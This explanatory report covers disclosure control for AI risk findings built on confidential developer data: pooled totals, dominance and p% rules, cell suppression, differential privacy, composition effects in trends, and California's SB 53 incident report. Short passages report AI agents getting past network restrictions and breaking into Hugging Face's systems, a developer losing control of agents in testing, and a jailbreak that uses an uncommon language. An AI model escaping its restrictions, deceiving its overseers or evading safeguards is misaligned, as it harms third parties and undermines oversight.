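# Publishing AI risk findings that rest on confidential evidence: pooling, anonymity, thresholds, redaction and restricted annexes

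## What is confidential, who must not learn it, and what readers need to know

Assessments of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on evidence that the public cannot see. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, tests its own systems, records what goes wrong, and publishes what it chooses to or what the law requires. An assessor is a panel, institute or agency that sees confidential evidence and publishes conclusions from it. The UK AI Security Institute does this in its trends report, and the state of California does it in its report on safety incidents.

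Developers usually share such evidence on condition that the assessor does not publish it. The assessor therefore alters its results before publication by adding several companies' figures together, leaving out names, giving ranges instead of exact numbers, or cutting passages. Statisticians call this disclosure control. Statistical offices, medicines regulators and weapons inspectors have worked this way for decades, and much of what people know about which methods work comes from them.

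### What developers hold

Much of the confidential evidence comes from testing. A model evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it can find security holes in software or guide a novice through laboratory work. Safeguards are measures developers use to keep a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. People or other AI systems test a safeguard by trying to bypass it and counting how often they succeed.

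Developers can run these tests on models that outsiders have never had access to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Someone who can test only released models therefore can't examine these companies' most capable systems.

Incident records are the other large body of confidential evidence. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at the developer OpenAI, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that it had kept internal. Outsiders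 therefore had no access to the model, and OpenAI held the logs of its own test runs. Hugging Face could study the break-in from its side, but it could learn what had happened in those runs only from OpenAI.

### Where international assessment stands

Two international bodies looked at this problem in 2026. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park mandated the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published its preliminary report in July.

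Bengio and colleagues list "information asymmetries" as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk, along with gaps in scientific understanding, market failures and poor coordination between institutions. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal evaluations, but they keep much of this undisclosed, and better science would not change that. Bengio and colleagues also found that developers and researchers report results on biological and chemical risks in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they are too sensitive, and that developers differ widely in how much they reveal about safeguards.

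The UN Panel observes that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts, apart from some legally required disclosures, mainly get the test data that developers choose to share. It concludes that without independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It adds that leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross internal risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation and no outside check.

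The two reports agree, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the Panel, and at least two other scientists, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, advised on the former and sit on the latter. However, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, so the firms with most reason to object to the description had a chance to do so.

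Both bodies have worked mainly from published material. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, pointed out that the interim edition of the first report had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. They saw a dilemma, because insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which industry holds. Bengio and colleagues still describe the 2026 edition as a synthesis of existing research.

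The UN Panel used somewhat more direct evidence in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026. The brief covers the Hugging Face incident and draws on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That is probably the best argument for having an assessor collect records from many developers. The assessor then holds, in one place, the material that each developer most wants to keep from the others.

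Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the Panel's second brief, which is about how countries can build their own AI capacity. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says the Panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

### From confidential evidence to a published finding

An assessor that gets access first agrees with the developer on what it may see, keep and publish, and whether the developer may read a draft. It then receives the developer's results or runs its own tests. If several developers take part, the assessor has to make their figures comparable, because one company may record as a "serious incident" what another treats as a routine bug. It draws its conclusion from the full evidence before applying disclosure control and publishing.

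A published finding can differ from the truth for two reasons. The developer may withhold information from the assessor, and disclosure control then removes some of the information the assessor did have. Pouget and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could influence what companies decide to share. Careful editing cannot restore what the assessor never received. Readers of the report can easily confuse the two kinds of gap.

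It is also hard to hide a company's identity in findings about frontier AI, because only a handful of companies develop it. A statistical office that publishes an average wage can hide each worker among millions. The Panel reports that institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, and that 91% of notable models came from private firms. The companies at the frontier are fewer still, and anyone who follows the industry can name them.

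### What needs protection, and from whom

The developer's identity is the most obvious thing to protect. The assessor may be allowed to publish that a model failed a test but not whose model it was. A company named alongside a bad result can lose customers or be sued, even if the result reveals nothing about how the company works.

Trade secrets are a different matter. Regulators often use the term commercially confidential information (CCI) for unpublished information whose release would harm a company's legitimate economic interest. The composition of a training dataset or the design of a filter could qualify. Because the interest must be legitimate, a company's reasons for secrecy matter. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep training data secret, such as protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security, but add that secrecy can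 also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

Hazardous detail is information that would help someone cause serious harm, whoever owns it. Researchers who study how much AI helps with weapons development may break national security law, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, merely by publishing their findings. A developer can let an assessor publish its name or even its trade secrets, but its permission does not make it any safer to publish a recipe for a toxin.

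One piece of text can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, the exact wording of a request that defeats a filter may show a competitor how the filter works and give a criminal a request to copy.

The people who should not learn these things also differ in what they want and what they already know. The press and public mostly want to know who did badly, and they start from what has already been published. A rival developer wants to know how the others build their systems and how it compares with them. It starts with far more information because it has its own confidential results, staff who used to work for competitors, and the means to test everyone's released models. An attacker wants a method that works and may not care whose model it works on.

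This is why a technique that is adequate against one reader can be useless against another. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe how users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data. Suppose an assessor finds this flaw in one developer's model and publishes the finding, naming the language but not the developer. Journalists cannot tell whose model failed. An attacker is barely hindered, because they can try the language on every model on the market in an afternoon. A rival that has already run the same test on the other companies' released models can identify the developer by elimination.

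If the assessor instead prints the name and cuts the language, the attacker has to search for the method, though he now knows where to start. The rival learns that a competitor has a problem, and the newspapers have a story to print.

### What readers need, and what it costs to tell them

Intended readers such as legislators, regulators, researchers and companies that build on the models need to know how bad a problem is, whether it affects one developer or all of them, whether it is getting better or worse, and how far they can rely on the findings. Someone choosing a supplier also needs to know which developers it affects. These readers rarely need a developer's source code or the text of a successful attack.

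An invented example lets us compare the techniques on the same data. Suppose an assessor tests each developer's model with the same fixed set of harmful requests. The safeguard failure rate is the share of those requests that the model helps with despite its safeguards. The assessor also counts serious incidents, using the same definition for every developer. Developer D takes part only in year 1, and Developer E joins in year 2.

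| Developer | Safeguard failure rate, year 1 | Safeguard failure rate, year 2 | Serious incidents, year 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 14% | 60 |
| B | 20% | 24% | 25 |
| C | 30% | 34% | 10 |
| D | 40% | (has left) | 5 |
| E | (not yet present) | 8% | (not yet present) |

The failure rates of A, B and C each rose by four percentage points. A has the lowest failure rate in year 1 but by far the most incidents. A company with many more users will see more incidents even if each conversation is safer. The incidents add up to 100, so each count is also a percentage of the total.

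The more an assessor publishes from a confidential table, the more readers learn and the more confidential information leaks. Publishing the whole table would reveal every figure. A statement that safeguards sometimes fail would leak nothing, but readers would learn little from it. Let *x* be the confidential table and *f*(*x*) the published statement. A reader who trusts the assessor learns that the true table belongs to *S*, the set of tables that would have produced the same statement. A statement that rules out more tables leaves a smaller *S* and tells the reader more, but a rival who reads it can rule out the same tables.

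The rival also has private knowledge, which lets him rule out further tables from *S*. Suppose the assessor publishes that the highest failure rate in year 1 was 40%, and everyone knows which four developers took part. The public learns that at least one of the four had that rate. Developer A knows that its own rate is 10%, so it learns that at least one of the other three had the 40% rate. Developer D, whose own rate is 40%, learns that none of its competitors did worse.

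Intended and unwanted readers often want different facts, so a report can inform one group without helping the other. For example, a legislator wants to know whether safeguards got worse across the industry, while an attacker wants the wording that got past them. An assessor can answer the legislator's question precisely without revealing any of that wording. It is harder when both kinds of reader want the same fact, such as when a buyer and a journalist want the same name.

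### The techniques

Call a developer whose confidential data enter a published result a contributor. The main techniques are then as follows.

- Pooling means publishing one total, average or extreme value for several contributors together.
- Anonymity means publishing a single developer's result without the developer's name.
- A threshold verdict is a statement that a result lies above or below a line, without the result itself.
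- A band is one of several fixed ranges that the assessor publishes in place of an exact figure.
- Redaction means removing marked passages from a document and publishing the rest.
- A restricted annex is a part of a report that the assessor gives only to named readers, such as member governments.

Assessors can combine these methods. They can also add a materiality statement to any of them, to disclose whether the withheld material would change the published conclusion.

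## Totals that reveal a single developer

A pooled total can reveal a single developer's figure even though it names nobody, because each contributor can subtract its own figure from the total. Statistical offices face this problem when they publish totals such as the turnover of all the mining companies in a region, since there may be only a few such companies and they know each other's business. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how these offices check a total before they publish it.

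Some tables count respondents, and others add up a quantity across respondents. The year 1 total of 100 serious incidents in the invented table is the second kind, although it looks like a count, because the assessor has promised to protect developers, not incidents. It is the sum of 60 incidents from A, 25 from B, 10 from C and 5 from D. A large total does not by itself protect a developer, because if all 100 incidents had come from A, the total would be A's figure.

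### Testing a total before publication

Let *T* be the total, *N* the number of contributors, and *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and so on their contributions, starting with the largest. Under the minimum-count rule, a total is unsafe if

*N* < *n*

The office chooses the minimum number of contributors, *n*, and usually sets it at 3. A total with one contributor is that contributor's figure, and if there are two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's exactly. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer on the practice of US federal agencies, notes that some agencies require at least 3 respondents and others at least 5. The 100 incidents come from four developers, so the total meets the minimum if *n* is 3 but not if it is 5. Two subsidiaries of one company count as a single contributor here, even if they report separately.

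The minimum-count rule only prevents exact disclosure. *Magnitude tabular data*, the handbook's chapter on sums, gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The region's total passes any reasonable minimum count but is a very good estimate of the big company's turnover.

The (*n*,*k*) dominance rule deals with this. A total is unsafe if the *n* largest contributors together hold more than *k* per cent of it:

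*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *T*

Some offices have used *n* = 1, which tests only the largest contributor's share. The handbook shows why that isn't enough. Suppose a total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. No one holds 90%, so the total passes a (1,90) rule. But the second company can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the first contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure. Setting *n* = 2 accounts for what the second company knows. In the invented table, A and B hold 85 of the 100 incidents, so the total fails a (2,80) rule.

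The *p*% rule starts from that subtraction. B knows that it had 25 incidents, and nobody can have fewer than zero, so A can have at most 100 − 25 = 75. This is 25% above the true figure of 60. The rule sets the smallest error that the office will accept, as a percentage of the largest contribution. A total is unsafe if

*T* − *c*₁ − *c*₂ < (*p*/100) × *c*₁

The left side is the 15 incidents that remain after subtracting A's and B's, and B's best estimate of A's count is too high by that amount. The total passes a 20% rule, which requires at least 12 remaining incidents, but fails a 30% rule, which requires 18. We only need to check the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest, because any other contributor working alone gets a worse estimate. A, for example, can conclude only that B has at most 40, which is 60% too high.

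The two kinds of rule can disagree even when an office tries to match them. The handbook treats a (2,80) rule as the counterpart of a 25% rule, but the invented total fails the (2,80) rule and just passes the 25% rule. The dominance rule compares the remaining 15 incidents with the total of 100, while the *p*% rule compares them with A's 60, of which 15 is exactly a quarter. The handbook recommends the *p*% rule because it is concerned with how closely someone can estimate A's figure, which has little to do with the size of the total.

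Offices must also keep the value of *p* secret. This is awkward for an assessor that wants to be open about its methods, though it can safely say which kind of rule it uses. Suppose the assessor announces that it applies a 20% rule and then publishes the total of 100, so B knows that the total passed. If A has *a* incidents, the others (apart from B) have 75 − *a*, which must be at least 0.2*a*, so *a* is at most 62.5. B's estimate was 25% too high before the announcement and is now 4% too high.

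If a total fails the test, the office can ask the contributors for permission to publish it anyway. Statisticians call this a waiver, and the US primer says it works best when only a few respondents need to agree. Here only A would need to agree. If A waives its protection, the office instead tests how closely A can estimate the figure of B, the largest developer that has not agreed. A's estimate is 60% too high, so the total now passes even the 30% rule. However, a large developer with a poor record has little reason to agree to a waiver.

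### Rivals who pool what they know

So far each rival has worked alone. The next table shows the highest number of incidents A could have had, as calculated by different readers of the same published total.

| Who does the subtraction | Incidents they already know of | Most that A can have had | Excess over the true 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | 0 | 100 | 67% |
| D | 5 | 95 | 58% |
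| C | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| B | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| B and C | 35 | 65 | 8% |
| B, C and D | 40 | 60 | 0% |

An assessor worried about two rivals working together can subtract a third contribution on the left side of the *p*% rule. That leaves 5 incidents, fewer than the 12 that a 20% rule requires.

The handbook says that a financial adviser who works for several of the companies would know as much as competitors who shared their figures with each other. It accepts that such a coalition of competitors may be "rather theoretical". In AI, an outside evaluator that has tested models for both B and C could be in the adviser's position. B can also estimate A's figure without knowing the others exactly. If it can guess that C and D had a combined total of between 7.5 and 22.5 incidents, it can place A between 52.5 and 67.5, which is within 12.5% of the true figure.

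A higher minimum count doesn't solve this, because the assessor rarely knows how much its readers know. The handbook gives the example of a total with 100 contributors, 99 of which must publish their own figures because they are listed on the stock market. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last one. To prevent this with a minimum count, an office would have to refuse every total with 100 contributors or fewer, and it would publish almost nothing.

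### Subtracting one published figure from another

An assessor that publishes more than one total can reveal a single developer's figure, even if each total passes every test. Suppose it reports 100 incidents for all four developers and, in another chapter, 95 for the three that offer a consumer chatbot. Anyone who knows that D has no consumer chatbot can subtract one total from the other and learn that D had 5 incidents. This method is called differencing, and it requires no confidential knowledge.

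Differencing is hardest to prevent in tables with row and column totals. For example, the assessor might sort the 100 incidents by type and by half-year.

| Type of incident | January–June | July–December | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by customers | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Security breach | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

All four loss-of-control incidents between January and June happened at A, so the assessor blanks out the 4, which statisticians call primary suppression. But any reader can still calculate 16 − 12 = 4. The assessor therefore has to hide a second figure in the same row, another in the same column, and a fourth to protect those two. These extra blanks are called secondary suppressions. Hiding all four figures for security breaches and loss of control gives this table:

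| Type of incident | January–June | July–December | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by customers | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Security breach | hidden | hidden | 26 |
| Loss of control | hidden | hidden | 16 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

A reader can still work out that the two hidden figures for January to June add up to 16, as do the two for loss of control. The figure that was 4 could now be anything from 0 to 16, a range the handbook calls the feasibility interval. An office should check that this range is wide enough, since a blank that could only be 3, 4 or 5 gives little protection. The assessor has had to hide three harmless figures to protect one sensitive one, and readers can no longer see that loss-of-control incidents tripled during the year.

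It is also easy to choose the wrong cells to blank. The US primer has an invented table with four rows and four columns in which every row and column with a blank has at least two. A reader can still add the first two rows together and subtract the second and third columns, which cancels all the unknowns except one, whose value is 1. A version that protects every sensitive figure has 9 of its 16 entries blank. Agencies use software to choose the blanks and check the result, and an assessor with a table of more than a few cells should do the same.

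### Adding noise

An office can also alter figures slightly instead of leaving them out. The US Census Bureau has done this with business data by multiplying each company's figures by its own secret factor before adding them up. Suppose the assessor raises or lowers each developer's incident count by 10%. If B, C and D subtract their combined true figures from the published total, their estimate of A is off by the same amount as the total, somewhere between 2 and 10 incidents. That loss of accuracy is acceptable if readers only need a rough total, though an error of 2 incidents doesn't protect A much.

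Differential privacy is a stricter form of the same idea. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and the Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Its appeal is that the guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows, so the assessor needn't guess who has talked to whom. As before, *x* is the confidential table, and *x*′ is the same table without one developer's data. A randomised method of publication *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair of tables and every set *O* of possible published results,

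P(*M*(*x*) in *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*x*′) in *O*)

and the same holds with *x* and *x*′ swapped. In words, the published result must be almost as likely without the developer as with it. The number ε (epsilon) controls how strict "almost" is. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one table as under the other.

The standard way to achieve this for a total is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale, which is also the average size of the error, has to be

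(the most that one contributor can change the total) / ε

In a census, one person changes the number of inhabitants by 1, so with ε = 1 the average error is 1 person, which hardly matters in a town of 50,000. In the invented table, removing A changes the total by 60. Noise that hides a contributor with up to 60 incidents must have a scale of 60/ε. With ε = 1, the average error is 60 incidents on a true total of 100, and the published total would be below zero about one time in eleven.

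The assessor could weaken the guarantee, but bringing the average error down to 5 incidents would need ε = 12. That allows one result to be over 160,000 times as likely with A as without it, which gives A little protection. The assessor could instead cap each developer at 20 incidents, so that noise of scale 20 would be enough. But the capped total is 20 + 20 + 10 + 5 = 55, so the cap removes nearly half of the incidents before the assessor adds any noise. Hiding only individual incidents would take noise of scale 1 and keep the total accurate, but B would learn almost as much about A as it did from the exact figure.

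Differential privacy works when no contributor matters much to the result, and in frontier AI the largest contributor may be most of the result.

### Precedents from industries with few companies

Competition authorities have faced a similar problem, because companies that see each other's prices can use them to collude. In the 1990s the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission told hospitals and other health care providers when they could join a survey of prices or wages without fearing an antitrust case. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine data from at least five providers, none with more than 25% of the weighted total, and no one could be able to identify a provider's prices from it. Lawyers called this a safety zone, and other industries adopted it.

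It is far stricter than the rules that statistical offices use. If no contributor holds more than 25% of a total, the second-largest can subtract its own share to get an upper limit on the largest's share. That limit will be at least 75% of the total, which is at least three times the largest's true share. The invented total falls well outside the zone because it has four contributors and one of them holds 60%.

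The Department of Justice withdrew the guidance in February 2023 and the Commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that the fixed conditions had not kept up with software that can draw conclusions from old and aggregated data. The agencies did not replace them with new numbers. An exchange that meets the old conditions may still be lawful, but companies can no longer count on that. The objection is serious for an AI assessor, because its contributors are unusually good at drawing conclusions from data. Five contributors, a 25% limit and a three-month delay are still a sensible starting point, but the assessor would have to test them against what a well-informed rival could work out.

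Countries report their greenhouse gas emissions to the UN in national inventories, broken down by type of source. In some countries a single factory makes a given chemical, so its emissions could reveal how much it produces. UN reporting rules let the country enter "C", for confidential, in place of the figure. The country can also combine those emissions with another source's, enter "IE", for "included elsewhere", and explain where it counted them. Other codes mean that an activity does not occur in the country or that nobody has estimated its emissions. Expert reviewers can ask to see the confidential data but must keep it secret.

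The codes let a reader distinguish between a hidden figure, a zero and a figure that nobody collected, though they hide a figure no better than a blank would. An AI incident report could adopt them with almost no extra work. Without them, a legislator who sees no entry under "loss of control" can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody looked, or the assessor left out a figure to protect the one company concerned.

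### California's incident report

California will soon have to deal with these problems. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, section 22757.13(g) of the Business and Professions Code requires the office to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the last one. The office must leave out anything that would "compromise the trade secrets or cybersecurity of a frontier developer", public safety or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit it from including.

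The subsection does not define "aggregated". It sets no minimum number of developers and no limit on one developer's share of a total, so the office will have to choose its own rules. Nobody can yet see what it has chosen, because the state's register of agency reports showed nothing filed as of August 2026. The register's entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gave the first due date as 1 January 2027.

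The first report may have very little to aggregate. The law covers the following events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, such as one of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
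- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A California Legislature analysis of the bill notes that amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The effect became clear in the summer of 2026, when state officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and these did not trigger the law either, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

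If the office has reviewed no incidents, it can say so, although zero is the only total that reveals every developer's exact figure. Few companies would object to that. Readers might wrongly conclude that nothing went wrong, so the report would need to explain how much falls below the threshold.

If there was one incident, every rule in this section forbids publishing anything specific about it. The developers that had none don't hide the one that did, because the count still describes a single company. Each of the others can rule itself out, and journalists can compare the report with the news. If two companies had incidents, each can subtract its own count from the total to learn the other's. With three, the office could publish a total if none of them dominated it, but probably couldn't break it down by type, by quarter or by whether the model was in internal use, which is a question on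 the incident form. The law requires every frontier developer to report, not only the largest, but there are still only a few.

Waiting for numbers to build up wouldn't help much. If the 2027 report gave a total of 4 and the 2028 report gave a two-year total of 7, readers could work out that the second year had 3. Combining figures with other states wouldn't help much either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that also cover incident reporting, but the frontier companies are largely the same in all three states, so a joint total would add few contributors. If the states publish separate totals under slightly different definitions, readers can subtract one from another.

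California may soon collect more incident reports. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. In November, an official report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Wider reporting would bring in more incidents and probably more developers, but one company could dominate the resulting totals. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

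Suppose the law had covered such events and the office had published a total of 100. Anyone who had read about the lawsuit could conclude that all the other developers together had fewer than 20. The same thing happens in the invented table if A's 60 incidents become public. Previously, C could conclude only that B had at most 90. Now C can subtract A's 60 and its own 10 and conclude that B had at most 30, which is 20% above the true figure. B has lost most of its protection without disclosing or agreeing to anything. The office therefore has to check what developers, courts and newspapers have already made public before it publishes each total, and it can't take the total back if more comes out later.

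The office can still report causes and remedies, often without using any numbers. It could say that incidents began in test environments with internet access and recommend that developers cut the connection, as long as the description fits more than one company. CalMatters, a Californian news site, pointed out that the public won't learn from the annual report which models pose a threat. Legislators may learn more, because the law allows the office and the attorney general to send them individual incident reports after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

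## Averages and trends when the contributors change

An average can pass every test for a safe total and still mislead readers, because the developers contributing to it change from year to year. In the invented table, the safeguard failure rates of A, B and C each rose by four percentage points between year 1 and year 2. The average still fell from 25% to 20%, because D left with a rate of 40% and E joined with a rate of 8%. A legislator who saw only the two averages would conclude that safeguards had improved. A composition effect is a change in a pooled figure caused by a change in who contributes, not by changes within any contributor.

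### Splitting the change into its parts

There are four developers in each year, so we can add up the changes and divide by four:

(12 + 8 − 40) / 4 = −5

The 12 is the combined increase at A, B and C, the 8 is E's rate and the 40 is D's. The sum is right, but because it compares E with zero, E seems to raise the average by 8/4 = 2 points even though it has the lowest failure rate. The sum also works only if the number of developers stays the same.

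It is more useful to compare the developers that left or joined with those that stayed. Economists split changes in an industry's average productivity in a similar way, since firms open and close all the time. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the average of the continuing developers in each year. Let *d* be the average of those that departed and *u* their share of the year 1 contributors, and let *e* be the average of those that entered and *v* their share of the year 2 contributors. Then

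change in the average = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) + *v* × (*e* − *m*₂) − *u* × (*d* − *m*₁)

In the invented table this is

(24 − 20) + ¼ × (8 − 24) − ¼ × (40 − 20) = 4 − 4 − 5 = −5

A, B and C raised the average by 4 points, E's arrival lowered it by 4 and D's departure lowered it by another 5. The assessor can calculate this because it has the whole table. A reader with only the two averages can't, and would see the same 25% and 20% if all four developers had stayed and each had improved by five points.

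Replacing the average with another summary doesn't help:

| Safeguard failure rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all contributors | 25% | 20% | −5 |
| Median | 25% | 19% | −6 |
| Best developer | 10% | 8% | −2 |
| Worst developer | 40% | 34% | −6 |
| Average of A, B and C only | 20% | 24% | +4 |

Every figure that covers all the contributors improves. Only the last row, which follows the same three developers, shows what happened to them.

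This problem is slightly different from Simpson's paradox, though people sometimes call it that. In Simpson's paradox, every group moves one way and the combined figure moves the other because the groups' relative sizes have changed. Suppose the assessor covers only A and C, and weights each developer's failure rate by its number of users. If they have equal numbers of users in year 1, the combined rate is 20%. If A has 90% of the users in year 2, the combined rate is 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 34% = 16%. The combined rate fell even though both developers got worse and nobody joined or left. A matched sample, which contains only the contributors present in both periods, would not fix this unless the assessor also held the weights constant.

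Whether to weight by size is a separate choice that depends on the question. An unweighted average describes the typical developer, while one weighted by users is closer to what the typical user faces. Suppose A has 70% of users in both years and each of the others has 10%. The weighted rate then rises slightly, from 16% in year 1 to 16.4% in year 2, whereas the unweighted average fell by five points. The weighted rate still understates the four-point rise at the continuing developers. Because A carries 70% of the weight, the assessor also faces the problem of a total with one dominant contributor again.

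### Why developers with bad results leave

An assessor that relies on voluntary cooperation can't assume that developers come and go at random. A developer that runs its own tests knows its results before the assessor does, and can use them to decide whether to take part. Composition effects can therefore bias the trend in a particular direction, whereas random changes in who contributes would only add noise.

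D has the most to lose by staying, because it would suffer more than A if someone worked out which company had the 40% rate or a court ordered the assessor to hand over its files. A may even welcome being listed as a participant. D's departure also makes the remaining developers look better, so neither they nor an assessor that hopes to show progress has much reason to draw attention to it. Once D has gone, C has the worst result and the strongest reason to leave next.

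If customers can see that one seller refuses to publish a test result that its competitors publish, they will suspect that the result is bad. A seller with a mediocre result then does better to publish it, since customers would otherwise assume something worse. But this pressure depends on people noticing that a result is missing. A developer that can leave a pooled report without an announcement avoids both publishing a bad result and raising suspicion.

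A developer may also hold back part of its evidence, for example by leaving out its weakest model or no longer sharing results on one type of misuse. The average would then improve even though the number of contributors stayed the same.

A company that leaves may have nothing to hide. It may have merged with another, stopped training frontier models or decided that taking part was too much work. The assessor often won't know why, and if it does, it may have promised not to say.

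The best protection is to settle the terms before anyone has seen a result. Developers could sign up for several years, agree on which models they will submit, and accept that the assessor will keep and count the results of any developer that withdraws partway through a round. Some developers might refuse to join on those terms, which is a real drawback, but they would be refusing before they knew their results.

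### Matched samples and what they give away

The most direct remedy is to publish the matched sample, which here means reporting that the average for A, B and C rose from 20% to 24%. This sample leaves out E, which may matter a lot if new companies tend to have weaker safeguards than established ones. It also shrinks as developers leave. If B left as well, only two would remain, too few to publish an average safely.

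A matched sample can also expose the developer that left. The assessor has already published an average of 25% for four developers in year 1. If it now reports that three of them had an average of 20% in that year, anyone can calculate

4 × 25 − 3 × 20 = 40

This is D's exact rate, and the same subtraction for year 2 gives E's 8%. Both calculations are differencing again, using averages instead of totals. Rounding gives only limited protection, because if the assessor rounds both averages to whole percentages, the reader can still place D between 36.5% and 43.5%.

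If the assessor instead published the two full averages and only the *change* in the matched sample, which is four points, readers could still learn about D's rate. The sum of all four rates fell from 100 to 80 while the sum of A, B and C's rates rose by 12, so D's rate in year 1 must have been 32 points higher than E's in year 2. The public can tell that D's rate was at least 32%, and E can add its own 8% to get D's exact rate of 40%.

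To protect D, the assessor has to withhold the full average for year 2. It can repeat the earlier average of 25% and add that the developers present in both years got worse by four points on average. Readers then learn nothing new about D, but they also don't learn the current average, and E's results don't affect any published figure until E's second year.

### Chain-linking

A matched sample covering ten years may contain no developers. Chain-linking avoids this by using a new matched sample for each pair of neighbouring years and joining the year-to-year changes into one series. Statistical offices do something similar with price indices, because shops keep replacing old products with new ones.

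In the invented table, the chain starts at 25 and rises by 4 to 29. If A leaves in year 3 and B, C and E each get worse by two points, the chain rises to 31. E now counts because it has two years of results.

The drawback of chaining is that the result can drift far from the actual level. The three developers left in year 3 would have rates of 26%, 36% and 10%, which average 24%, not 31%. Because the chain shows how continuing developers' rates have changed, the assessor should publish it as an index and explain that it isn't a failure rate. Any error in one link also carries over into every later year.

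Chain-linking also assumes, in effect, that developers that leave would have changed as much as those that stayed. If D had stayed and got worse by the same four points as the others, and E had never joined, the average would have been exactly 29%. But suppose D left because its new model had a failure rate of 60%. The average for the original four would then have been 33%, and neither the chain nor the matched sample would show it. Both methods remove the false improvement caused by D's departure, but neither can recover D's missing result.

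### Counting departures and showing the spread

The assessor should therefore publish how many contributors joined and how many left. With a single line such as "One developer left and one joined", readers know not to treat the fall from 25% to 20% as progress. They can also see that a developer has stopped contributing, which removes much of the benefit of leaving quietly. The assessor should give both numbers rather than the net change, which would be zero here even though the contributors changed.

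If the assessor announces that a developer has left, people will try to guess which one, and with so few companies in the industry they may well succeed. A developer that left for an innocent reason could then come under suspicion. Developers have less reason to complain if they know from the start that the assessor will announce every departure, and they can explain their own reasons for leaving if they want to.

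Measures of spread, the other common suggestion, would not have helped much here. The gap between the best and the worst developer narrows from 30 points to 26, and the standard deviation (how far the rates typically lie from their average) falls from about 11 points to about 10. A reader would conclude that the industry had improved and that the worst developers were catching up. Publishing the highest and lowest rates would also disclose two developers' exact figures.

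Showing the spread of changes among the developers that stayed is more informative. "All three continuing developers got worse" contradicts the impression given by the averages without disclosing any figures. However, readers who know which three developers stayed will know that each of them got worse. "Most continuing developers got worse" would leave readers unsure about any particular developer, but it is less precise.

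### How bank supervisors handle it

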